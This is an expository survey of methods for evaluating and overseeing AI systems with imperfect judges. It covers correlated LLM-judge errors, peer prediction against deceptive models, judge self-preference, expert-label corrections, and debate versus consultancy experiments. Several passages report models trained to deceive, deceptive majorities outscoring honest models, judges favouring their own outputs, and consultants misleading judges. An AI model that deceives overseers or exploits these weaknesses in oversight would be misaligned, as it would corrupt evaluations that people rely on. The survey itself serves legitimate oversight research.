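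Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. The accepted answers were the majority views of 100 people on questions that are often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But the effective number of judges was also about 2 on a benchmark where they chose the better of two responses.

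The bias in an agreement-based accuracy estimate depends on how dependent the judges are on one another. Ameur and colleagues point out that a lab can't determine this from three judges' verdicts, so it needs other data, such as human labels. In their simulation, the estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' dependence grew, while random human checks on 10% of cases kept the error below 1 point at every level of dependence tested.

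Agreement-based estimates are still useful if the alternative is to treat one judge as infallible. A simulation study of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

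Peer prediction also compares answers with one another, but it doesn't simply reward agreement. Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? Most people say three, including those who set the question for the 1982 SAT (an American college entrance exam), but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows the answer is four can predict that others will say three, but someone who believes it is three is unlikely to predict that a better-informed person will say four.

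Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turn this into a score for language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after it reads another's. The model whose answer the expert has just read gets

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

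If reading one model's answer raises the probability of another model's answer from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If a misleading answer lowers that probability from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.7. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and combines the scores, without anyone having to know the correct answer.

The guarantee is about incentives. If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, no model can expect a higher score by lying while the others are honest. Honest answering is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are many models and experts drawn from the same population.

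An honest answer here reports what the model believes, and the score doesn't estimate how often those beliefs are true. If all the models learned the same false claim from their training data, repeating it would help the expert predict the other models' answers and would score well. The theorems also don't rule out models coordinating on a lie.

The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the expert was 100 times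 smaller than the models it scored. They argue that this happens because a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it depends more on the answer it has read, and a misleading answer does more harm to its prediction.

The score is noisy on single questions. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered, the honest one got the higher score between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. Averaging over many questions helps only where higher scores go with higher accuracy. Across models and topics, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A lab that chose the highest-scoring model in general knowledge would tend to choose a less accurate one.

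How well the score tracks correctness also depends on the choice of expert. For individual answers, the correlation between the two was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Because correctness is either 0 or 1, the correlation would be small even for a good score, but that doesn't explain a negative one. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best, so in practice the method needs some ground truth.

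In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. A group of models with similar training could plausibly contain a majority that misleads in the same way, and a lab without the right answers wouldn't know whether its group did.

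### Can more proxy data reveal a bias?

A target of 82 with no bias and a target of 76 with a bias of 6 produce the same readings, so collecting more readings doesn't show which explanation is right.

A second proxy can reveal a bias but can't rule one out. If experts approve 82% of reports and a panel of models approves 70%, at least one figure is wrong. If both approve 82%, they may be missing the same errors. To establish that a proxy is unbiased, the lab therefore needs information beyond the proxy data. Knowing that the cases were drawn at random rules out bias in their selection, but not bias from the experts' mistakes.

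To measure how often experts miss errors, the lab could plant errors in 200 reports and count how many the experts approve. If they approve 50, or a quarter, then an approval rate of 82% on the agent's reports implies that 76% are sound, assuming that experts never reject a sound report. But the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the agent's real ones, and the lab can compare them only with real errors that someone has already found.

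## Which judge errors reverse a ranking, and how far can expert labels repair them?

A judge's bias doesn't change the order of two AI agents if it is the same for both, as with the oversight methods compared earlier. The order can change when the judge overrates one agent by more than the other.

Suppose 80% of agent A's reports and 76% of agent B's are sound. A model judge approves 90% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones, whichever agent wrote them. It then approves 76% of A's reports and 73.2% of B's, so A still ranks higher. But if B writes so fluently that the judge approves 40% of its unsound reports, B's approval rate rises to 78% and the ranking reverses.

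Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define judge bias as the judge's average score for a model minus the model's true average score:

judge bias = share of reports wrongly approved − share wrongly rejected

In the second case, the bias is −4 points for A and +2 for B. This 6-point difference is larger than A's true lead of 4, so the order flips. Dorner and colleagues show that, with enough data, the ranking is correct if every model's bias is smaller than half the smallest true gap between any two models. Here that means less than 2 points in either direction. The condition is not necessary, because the order was still right in the first case, where the biases were −4 and −2.8.

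### How a weaker judge can reverse the whole order

A judge that is usually right can still rank every model in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and the lab uses its answers as the answer key. Every model gets those same 80 right, plus some of the other 20. Each time a model correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, it loses a point, so the more accurate models score lower.

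| | True accuracy | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 80% | 100% |
| Slightly better model | 85% | 95% |
| Much better model | 95% | 85% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 80% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that this complete reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions when the models correctly answer every question the judge does. As evidence that this condition is plausible, they cite earlier work on real classifiers, which found few questions that the worse of two models got right and the better one got wrong.

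They also tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They invented several models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, then graded these models and Claude itself using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 gets 84% of the questions right, but the resulting ranking was badly wrong. When they graded ten leading models using answers from Llama 3 70B, which has 79% accuracy, the order was still heavily scrambled, though not fully reversed.

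A much less accurate judge did better, ranking the models almost perfectly even though it gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. Its mistakes were unrelated to the models' own, so they acted like the unbiased label noise discussed earlier and only shrank the gaps between the models' scores. GPT-4 and Llama make some of the same mistakes as the models they judge, and they mark those mistakes as correct.

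### What an agreement rate guarantees

Developers often justify a model judge by how often it agrees with experts. If it agrees with them on a share r of a model's reports, the other 1 − r could all be wrong approvals or all be wrong rejections. The bias for that model can therefore be as large as 1 − r in either direction, and for two models the biases can point in opposite directions. Agreement of r guarantees the right order only when the true gap is larger than

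2(1 − r)

At 95% agreement on each agent's reports, a judge's errors can shift the measured gap between two agents by up to 10 points. Suppose 82% of one agent's reports are sound and 74% of another's. If all the judge's mistakes on the first agent are wrong rejections and all those on the second are wrong approvals, it scores the first at 77% and the second at 79%, reversing their ranking.

GPT-4 agrees with experts 85% of the time on a chatbot benchmark called MT-Bench. At that rate, the guarantee covers only gaps above 30 points. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by a few points at most, so for the guarantee to cover such gaps, a lab would need agreement above 99% for every model it compares. The guarantee assumes the worst case, and a judge with 95% agreement may well rank closer models correctly. But the agreement rate alone can't show whether it does, because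 it doesn't distinguish wrong approvals from wrong rejections.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

The judge in the table gets a perfect score because its answers are compared with themselves. Judges that read and assess answers also tend to favour their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight models on medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest, and neither answer quality nor presentation order explained the effect.

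A shift of 1.22 places is large for models of similar quality. Five of the eight had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so if a lab relied on one judge, that judge's own model could move across almost the whole group. The lab couldn't correct for this by subtracting 1.22 places, because the effect varied a lot between judges. If all eight models served as judges, only one of each model's eight votes would come from itself, which would shift its average rank by about 0.15.

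Self-preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that process images as well as text. All of them favoured their own outputs, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Among models built on Qwen, the judge also favoured the other model in 9 of the 12 pairings of different models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behave similarly to them, which resembles the congeniality bias of causal inference. It also cites work that connects self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text.

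A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. According to *Who Judges Matters*, some researchers therefore use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality, while others adjust for quality statistically. A lab can avoid part of the problem by using a judge unrelated to any candidate. If all the candidates are versions of one model, a related judge may favour them about equally, and the bias would mostly cancel out.

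### Correcting the judge with a few expert labels

Instead of looking for each bias separately, the lab can measure their total effect. It has the judge score all of an agent's reports and experts check a random sample, then computes

corrected score = judge's average on all reports + average of (expert − judge) on the checked reports

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced as a way to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For the two agents above, the average correction raises A by 4 points to 80% and lowers B by 2 points to 76%, so A is ahead again. Each agent needs its own correction, so experts have to check reports from both.

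The formula is a doubly robust estimate in which an expert check takes the place of a medical treatment. Let m be the judge's score for a report, Y the expert's verdict and p the probability that an expert checks the report. The lab assigns each report the value

ψ = m + (Y − m) / p if an expert checked it

ψ = m otherwise

If experts check 100 of 10,000 reports, p is 0.01 and each difference between expert and judge is multiplied by 100. Dividing the sum of these multiplied differences by 10,000 gives the average difference over the 100 checked reports, so the average of ψ is the corrected score. *PPI++* (2023) writes the method in this form, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes it as a special case of the augmented estimators that statisticians use for missing data.

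Because the lab sets p itself, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge is fixed. A lab that tuned its judge's prompt on the 100 expert labels would therefore need new labels for the correction.

### What 100 expert labels are worth

A bad judge can make the corrected score noisier than the experts' verdicts alone. *PPI++* therefore gives the judge a weight λ, which the lab estimates from the data:

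corrected score = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other reports − judge's average on the checked ones)

If the judge rates the checked reports lower than the rest, the experts' sample is probably unusually poor, and the formula adjusts their average upwards. The better the judge predicts the experts' verdicts, the closer λ should be to 1, at least when the judge and the experts approve similar shares. If the judge's verdicts don't help predict the experts', λ is zero and the estimate is just the experts' average.

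With the best λ and many more judged reports than checked ones, n expert labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts on the agent's reports. For example, suppose experts approve 80% of the reports, and the judge approves 92% of those and 32% of the rest. The judge also approves 80% overall, and ρ is 0.6. Then 100 expert labels are worth 100 / 0.64, or about 156. If the lab used the simple correction, in which λ is 1, they would be worth 125.

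| Correlation between judge and experts | Worth of 100 expert labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.71 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the agent's score falls from 4.0 points to 3.2, which is still too large to compare two similar agents reliably. If two agents differed by 2 points and answered different questions, the lab would need about 1,390 expert labels per agent with the judge, or 2,160 without it, to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly.

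The lab can save some labels by giving both agents the same questions and choosing the weights that make the estimated gap between them as precise as possible. Dorner and colleagues point out that if the lab does this for many pairs, each agent gets a different estimated score in each comparison, so A could beat B and B beat C while C beats A.

A judge can agree with experts often even when its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs. If an agent's reports are sound 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of them at random, the judge agrees with perfect experts on 82% of reports and has no bias. But its verdicts carry no information about which reports are sound, so adding them to 100 expert labels makes an estimate no more precise. Balanced agreement is a more informative measure. It is the average of the share of sound reports that the judge approves and the share of unsound reports that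 it rejects. For the random judge, this is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

### Why the judge can at most double the labels

Labs most want a judge's help when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any existing one. Dorner and colleagues prove that the correction can then at most double the value of the expert labels, however many reports the judge scores. This limit applies when the judge misjudges an agent's reports at least as often as the agent gets its task wrong.

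For instance, suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 reports are unsound and the judge is wrong about 100 reports. If the judge catches all the unsound reports, its 100 mistakes are all false alarms, so half of the 200 reports it rejects are sound. If it catches only 60, it misses 40 and its other 60 mistakes are false alarms, so half of the 120 reports it rejects are sound. In both cases, a rejection is right only half the time, and experts still have to find out how many of the rejected reports are unsound.

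The judge that catches everything is the more useful of the two. Its correlation with the experts is 0.67, which makes 100 expert labels worth 180. As the agent and the judge both improve, those 100 labels become worth close to 200, but never more. Yet the judge is right about 90% of the reports, which would look like an impressive agreement rate.

If the judge knows only what the better model also knows, as in the yes-or-no example, the gain is at most 12.5%. For the slightly better model in that table, 100 expert labels would be worth 101.

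Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can gain more from the same yes-or-no verdicts. Their experiments gave smaller gains than the theory allows. On MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared the answers of six chatbots, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly doubled the effective number of labels for some models but never fully doubled it.

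A judge that reported probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped somewhat more. With the probabilities Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. Computing the gain separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects made little difference, and it exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

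The limit on the gain is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the agent, the limit is a factor of eight. Debate is meant to create this advantage, because the judge only has to check one disputed paper, while the agent had to review the whole literature. The same limit applies to cheap human raters when the lab corrects their verdicts with expert labels.

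### Correcting by the judge's error rates

If the lab already knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards from the approval rate. Medical researchers use this method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let a₁ be the share of sound reports that the judge approves and a₀ the share of unsound ones that it approves. Then

true share of sound reports = (approval rate − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

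For agent A in the opening example, the correction gives (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%, which is correct. But if the lab reuses A's error rates for B, it gets 83% instead of 76%, because the judge approves more of B's unsound reports, and the correction still wrongly ranks B above A. It fixes the ranking only if the lab measures the error rates separately for each agent, which takes expert labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference, using those same labels, has strictly smaller variance than the correction in large samples.

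In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate an agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the combination that best explains both the expert labels and the judge's verdicts, while keeping the judge's error rates within set bounds. These bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they took them from the expert labels, as the ranges that contain each error rate with 75% probability.

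Expert labels would be much more informative if the judge's error rates were known exactly. By Shen and colleagues' formula, having a judge with a correlation of 0.6 score another 9,900 reports would then make 100 expert labels as informative as about 3,660. With the same data, prediction-powered inference makes them as informative as about 155, because it has to learn the judge's bias from the 100 reports the experts checked. But Shen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true error rates in advance, and wrong values cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. In the example with 80% approval, a lab that believed the judge approved 27% of unsound reports, when it really approved 32%, would estimate from unlimited judge verdicts alone that 81.5% of reports were sound.

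The measured gains were much smaller. On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe chatbot answers, the bounds reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as adding 10% more expert labels. Splitting the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when expert labels were few.

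The method assumes that the expert labels are correct, that both sets of reports are random samples from the same agent, and that the judge's error rates are the same throughout each group. It uses the expert labels both to set the bounds and to fit the model. This worked in the experiments, but Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover it. The method accepts a little bias in exchange for less noise, so it is best suited to measuring one agent with few labels. If two agents are nearly equal, a small bias that differs between them could still determine which one ranks higher.

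### When experts can reasonably disagree

All these corrections treat the expert's verdict as the truth, but some questions have more than one reasonable verdict. For example, whether a report's evidence "supports" its conclusion depends partly on how strict a standard the rater uses, and a rater may find both yes and no defensible. Most rating forms still ask for a single answer, and the lab then combines the answers into one "gold" label per report.

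Suppose ten experts rate a report. Four think it is clearly supported, three think it clearly isn't, and three could accept either answer. If the last three choose "supported" when forced to pick one, the vote is 7 to 3 and the gold label is "supported". Suppose a judge run many times on the same report splits in the same proportions, but picks "unsupported" whenever it could accept either answer. It then picks "unsupported" 60% of the time, so the lab marks it wrong. If the form had asked for every reasonable answer, the judge and the experts would have matched, with both accepting "supported" 70% of the time and "unsupported" 60% of the time.

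Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic. Judges chosen by single-answer ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen by ratings that allowed several answers. In the toxicity task, the judge that was truly best came second to last when they scored it against single answers.

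The ranking changes because models differ in how they choose when several answers seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues estimated that a judge that had called a summary "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Collecting more single-answer ratings doesn't solve the problem, because infinitely many combinations of underlying opinions would produce the same single answers.

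The size of the effect is less certain. The datasets recorded only one answer per person for each item, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would also have accepted another answer, and they repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that this was rare, comparing the full spread of the judge's answers with that of the human answers worked nearly as well as their own method. The gap widened once they assumed that about 20–30% of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Comparing only the most common answers was a poor way to choose a judge even below that level.

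The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "both are reasonable" and tell raters when to use it. Alternatively, the lab can ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, which may take them longer, and compare how often people and the judge accept each answer. A lab that already has thousands of single-answer ratings can keep them and collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings in total were enough to choose judges almost as well as if every rating had allowed several answers.

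## Do sandwiching experiments show which oversight protocol is best?

Researchers have used sandwiching experiments to compare debate, consultancy and other oversight protocols, but so far they haven't found one that is best overall. In these experiments, a non-expert works with a more capable model on questions they can't answer themselves, and the researchers check the results against experts' answers. Debate usually beats consultancy when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. If the consultant can choose its own answer, or if debate is compared with a judge working alone, the winner depends on the task, the judge and the measure of success.

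### How the design works

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was health advice from the language model GPT-3. It had learned from a great deal of medical text, so it could probably give better advice than laypeople on the internet, though not better than a doctor. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the laypeople and the doctors. The laypeople must get the model to give advice that doctors would endorse, without any doctor's help.

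The doctors only grade the final result. In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed with a reader that training should use no data from the experts. If the laypeople could use even a few answers from doctors, their success wouldn't show that the method works where nobody has the expertise.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned this proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways of getting the model to do the task until they are convinced that it does it well. Experts then compare the result with a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again, looking for one that works on the first attempt, across many tasks, before any expert has commented. Because the non-experts decide when to stop, they have to recognise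 when the model has become reliable as well as get good answers from it.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their own experiment by using questions with known answers instead of experts, and by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it. The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had to answer the QuALITY questions within five minutes.

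| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task who scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real overseer never does. Even so, they were often wrong when they felt sure. Answers with the highest possible confidence in the vote, 99%, were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

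This experiment compared conversation only with having no protocol, so it couldn't rank protocols. The participants may not have done much overseeing either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that people were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But it is consistent with participants simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

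That strategy can produce most of the gain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 40% + 60% × 0.25 = 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, deferring to it on the unknown questions gives 40% + 60% × 0.6 = 76%. These figures are close to the measured ones, even though the person never catches the model's mistakes. If the model knew everything the person knows and was still right 60% of the time overall, deferring would give 60%, which is no gain over the model alone. Recchia and colleagues expect the gain to disappear in this way as models improve.

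### How to create an overseer who doesn't know

Researchers have made judges ignorant in several ways, and each one omits part of the lab's problem.

One way to give judges less information than the debaters is to hide a text from them. Michael and colleagues asked judges about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judges started with little idea which of the two answers was right, giving each a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. The debaters could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, so the judges always had some evidence that nobody could fake. This tests whether debaters bring out the right evidence, because the judges would have had little trouble with the questions after reading the story. But a lab's judge can usually open the sources of a research report and may still not understand the statistics.

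A weaker model can also serve as the judge, with nothing hidden from it. This creates a gap in skill and is cheap enough for large experiments, such as the one in which Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls. But a model judge may not have a person's weaknesses, and its results depend on its training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers have trained current models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, widened the gap by giving some of the stronger models a calculator that the judge didn't have.

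Finally, researchers can give people questions from fields they don't know, which comes closest to the lab's situation. Recchia and colleagues used questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants may still know some answers, and careful human work is expensive. In the larger of the team's two studies, 106 people answered 48 questions each at $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 before bonuses.

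A later section examines whether rankings from these designs hold on questions without known answers.

### Debate against consultancy

The main comparisons differ in almost every respect. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of hidden stories as Michael and colleagues, but their debaters were mostly models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Elasky and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a source of training rewards. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a protocol in which the two models try to agree.

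| Experiment | Judges | Questions | Consultant argues for | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Hidden stories | Assigned answer, half wrong | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Hidden stories | Assigned answer, half wrong | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | Mostly hidden stories | Assigned answer, half wrong | Higher | Lower |
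| Kenton and colleagues | Four models | Nine tasks, 128 questions each | Assigned answer, half wrong | Higher | Lower |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with prior views | COVID-19 claims | For or against the judge's view | 70% of 448 | 60% of 448 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five models | 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles | Its own answer | Higher in three of five pairings | No clear difference in the other two |
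| Jiang and colleagues | Two models | 620 expert-level questions | Its own answer (two consultants) | 49% | 57% |

Most of Michael and colleagues' debaters were members of New York University's debate team. In earlier experiments on similar stories, human debaters hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. In consultancy, 52% of judges' mistakes involved a dishonest consultant who withheld the decisive evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. However, the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over time, so differences between participants may explain part of debate's 10-point lead.

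Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the students, apparently because GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that debate will become more useful as models get better at deception. This is plausible, but the samples were small, so the 2-point difference between GPT-4's debates and consultancies has a margin of error of about 12 points.

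If that is right, more persuasive debaters should make judges more accurate and stronger consultants should make them less accurate, and Khan and colleagues found both effects. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters help, but the effect was smaller and less consistent outside the hidden-text tasks.

Another doubt about Michael and colleagues' result is that their judges had no opinions about the stories. The COVID-19 experiment partly addresses this because it tested people with prior views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61% to 60%.

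### Does debate beat a judge working alone?

A lab can skip the debate if the judge does just as well without help. In Khan's and Kenton's experiments, judges who couldn't read the text did better with debate than without help, except for Kenton's weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge in Kenton's study did even better when it could read the text itself.

The advantage mostly disappeared on tasks without hidden texts. Kenton and colleagues used five such tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Debate made GPT-3.5 a more accurate judge, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Khan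 and colleagues also found no benefit on tasks without hidden texts, though they tested this only with judges that were the same model as the debaters.

Jiang and colleagues' judges were right 20% of the time alone and 49% after a debate, which seems to contradict this. But the debate also gave them two answers to choose between, and the study kept only questions on which exactly one of the two debaters was right. A judge who flipped a coin between the debaters would have scored 50%.

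### Why it matters who picks the consultant's answer

Kenton and colleagues warn that a consultant with a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer is a weak baseline for debate, because a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who half the time hears only the wrong side. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also limit debate's lead to this condition when they summarise these experiments.

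The assignment matters because debate and consultancy tend to fail in different ways. In the invented figures below, a judge assesses an agent's reports after hearing either the agent alone or the agent and a critic. The last column shows the results for a judge who approves everything.

| | Consultancy | Debate | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 95% | 85% | 100% |
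| Wrong answers rejected | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | 57.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy if a fifth are wrong | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 if a fifth are wrong | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Compared with consultancy, debate raises the judge's rejection rate by 10 percentage points for right answers and 30 for wrong ones. With those same rates, debate is 10 points more accurate than consultancy when half the agent's answers are wrong, but 2 points less accurate when a fifth are. Consultancy is more accurate whenever the agent is right more than 75% of the time.

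When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of questions about hidden texts, 84% of those without hidden texts and 71% of those with images. The judge was about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates where one debater chose its answer in the same way, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. As a result, consultancy was more accurate overall on hidden texts. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, while weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

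Assigning the answers also changes which wrong answers the judge sees. A model that chooses freely is wrong mostly on hard questions, where the judge needs the most help. An assigned consultant also has to defend wrong answers to easy questions, and the judge can catch those more easily. Models trained to be honest may also argue badly for an assigned position.

### When does debate produce better training rewards?

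Elasky and colleagues avoided forced lies altogether. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution, and in debate a critic then agreed or disagreed. The judge had to label the solution right or wrong. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however common they are. For each group,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the example with a fifth of 100 answers wrong, the judge in the debate catches 10 of the 20 wrong answers, misses 10 and rejects 12 right ones. F1 for wrong answers is therefore 20/42, or 0.48, against 0.29 for consultancy. This explains why debate wins on macro-F1 in the table but loses on accuracy.

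| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how many right ones the judge rejected. Debate thus avoided most of the drawback that Kenton and colleagues had found, perhaps because the critic was free to agree.

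Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the correct verdicts they reviewed, the successful judges had usually done their own checking. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data don't establish whether either would be enough alone. A lab can test for both in advance on problems with known answers.

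The critic's first statement produced nearly all the benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found that one round worked as well as three, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no effect from doubling the number of turns. A lab that wants better labels can probably use a single critique and skip the rebuttals. These experiments don't show whether rebuttals would help in training, because none of them trained a policy on the verdicts.

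### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for a protocol meant to keep models honest. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the model picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so the judge would be just as accurate. Yet OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the model would get the same reward for lying.

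They propose to measure the difference between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty. An agent argues once for the true answer and once for the false one, and the judge states a probability each time. Let p_T be the judge's probability for the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_F the probability for the false answer after the agent has argued for that. Then

agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

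If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

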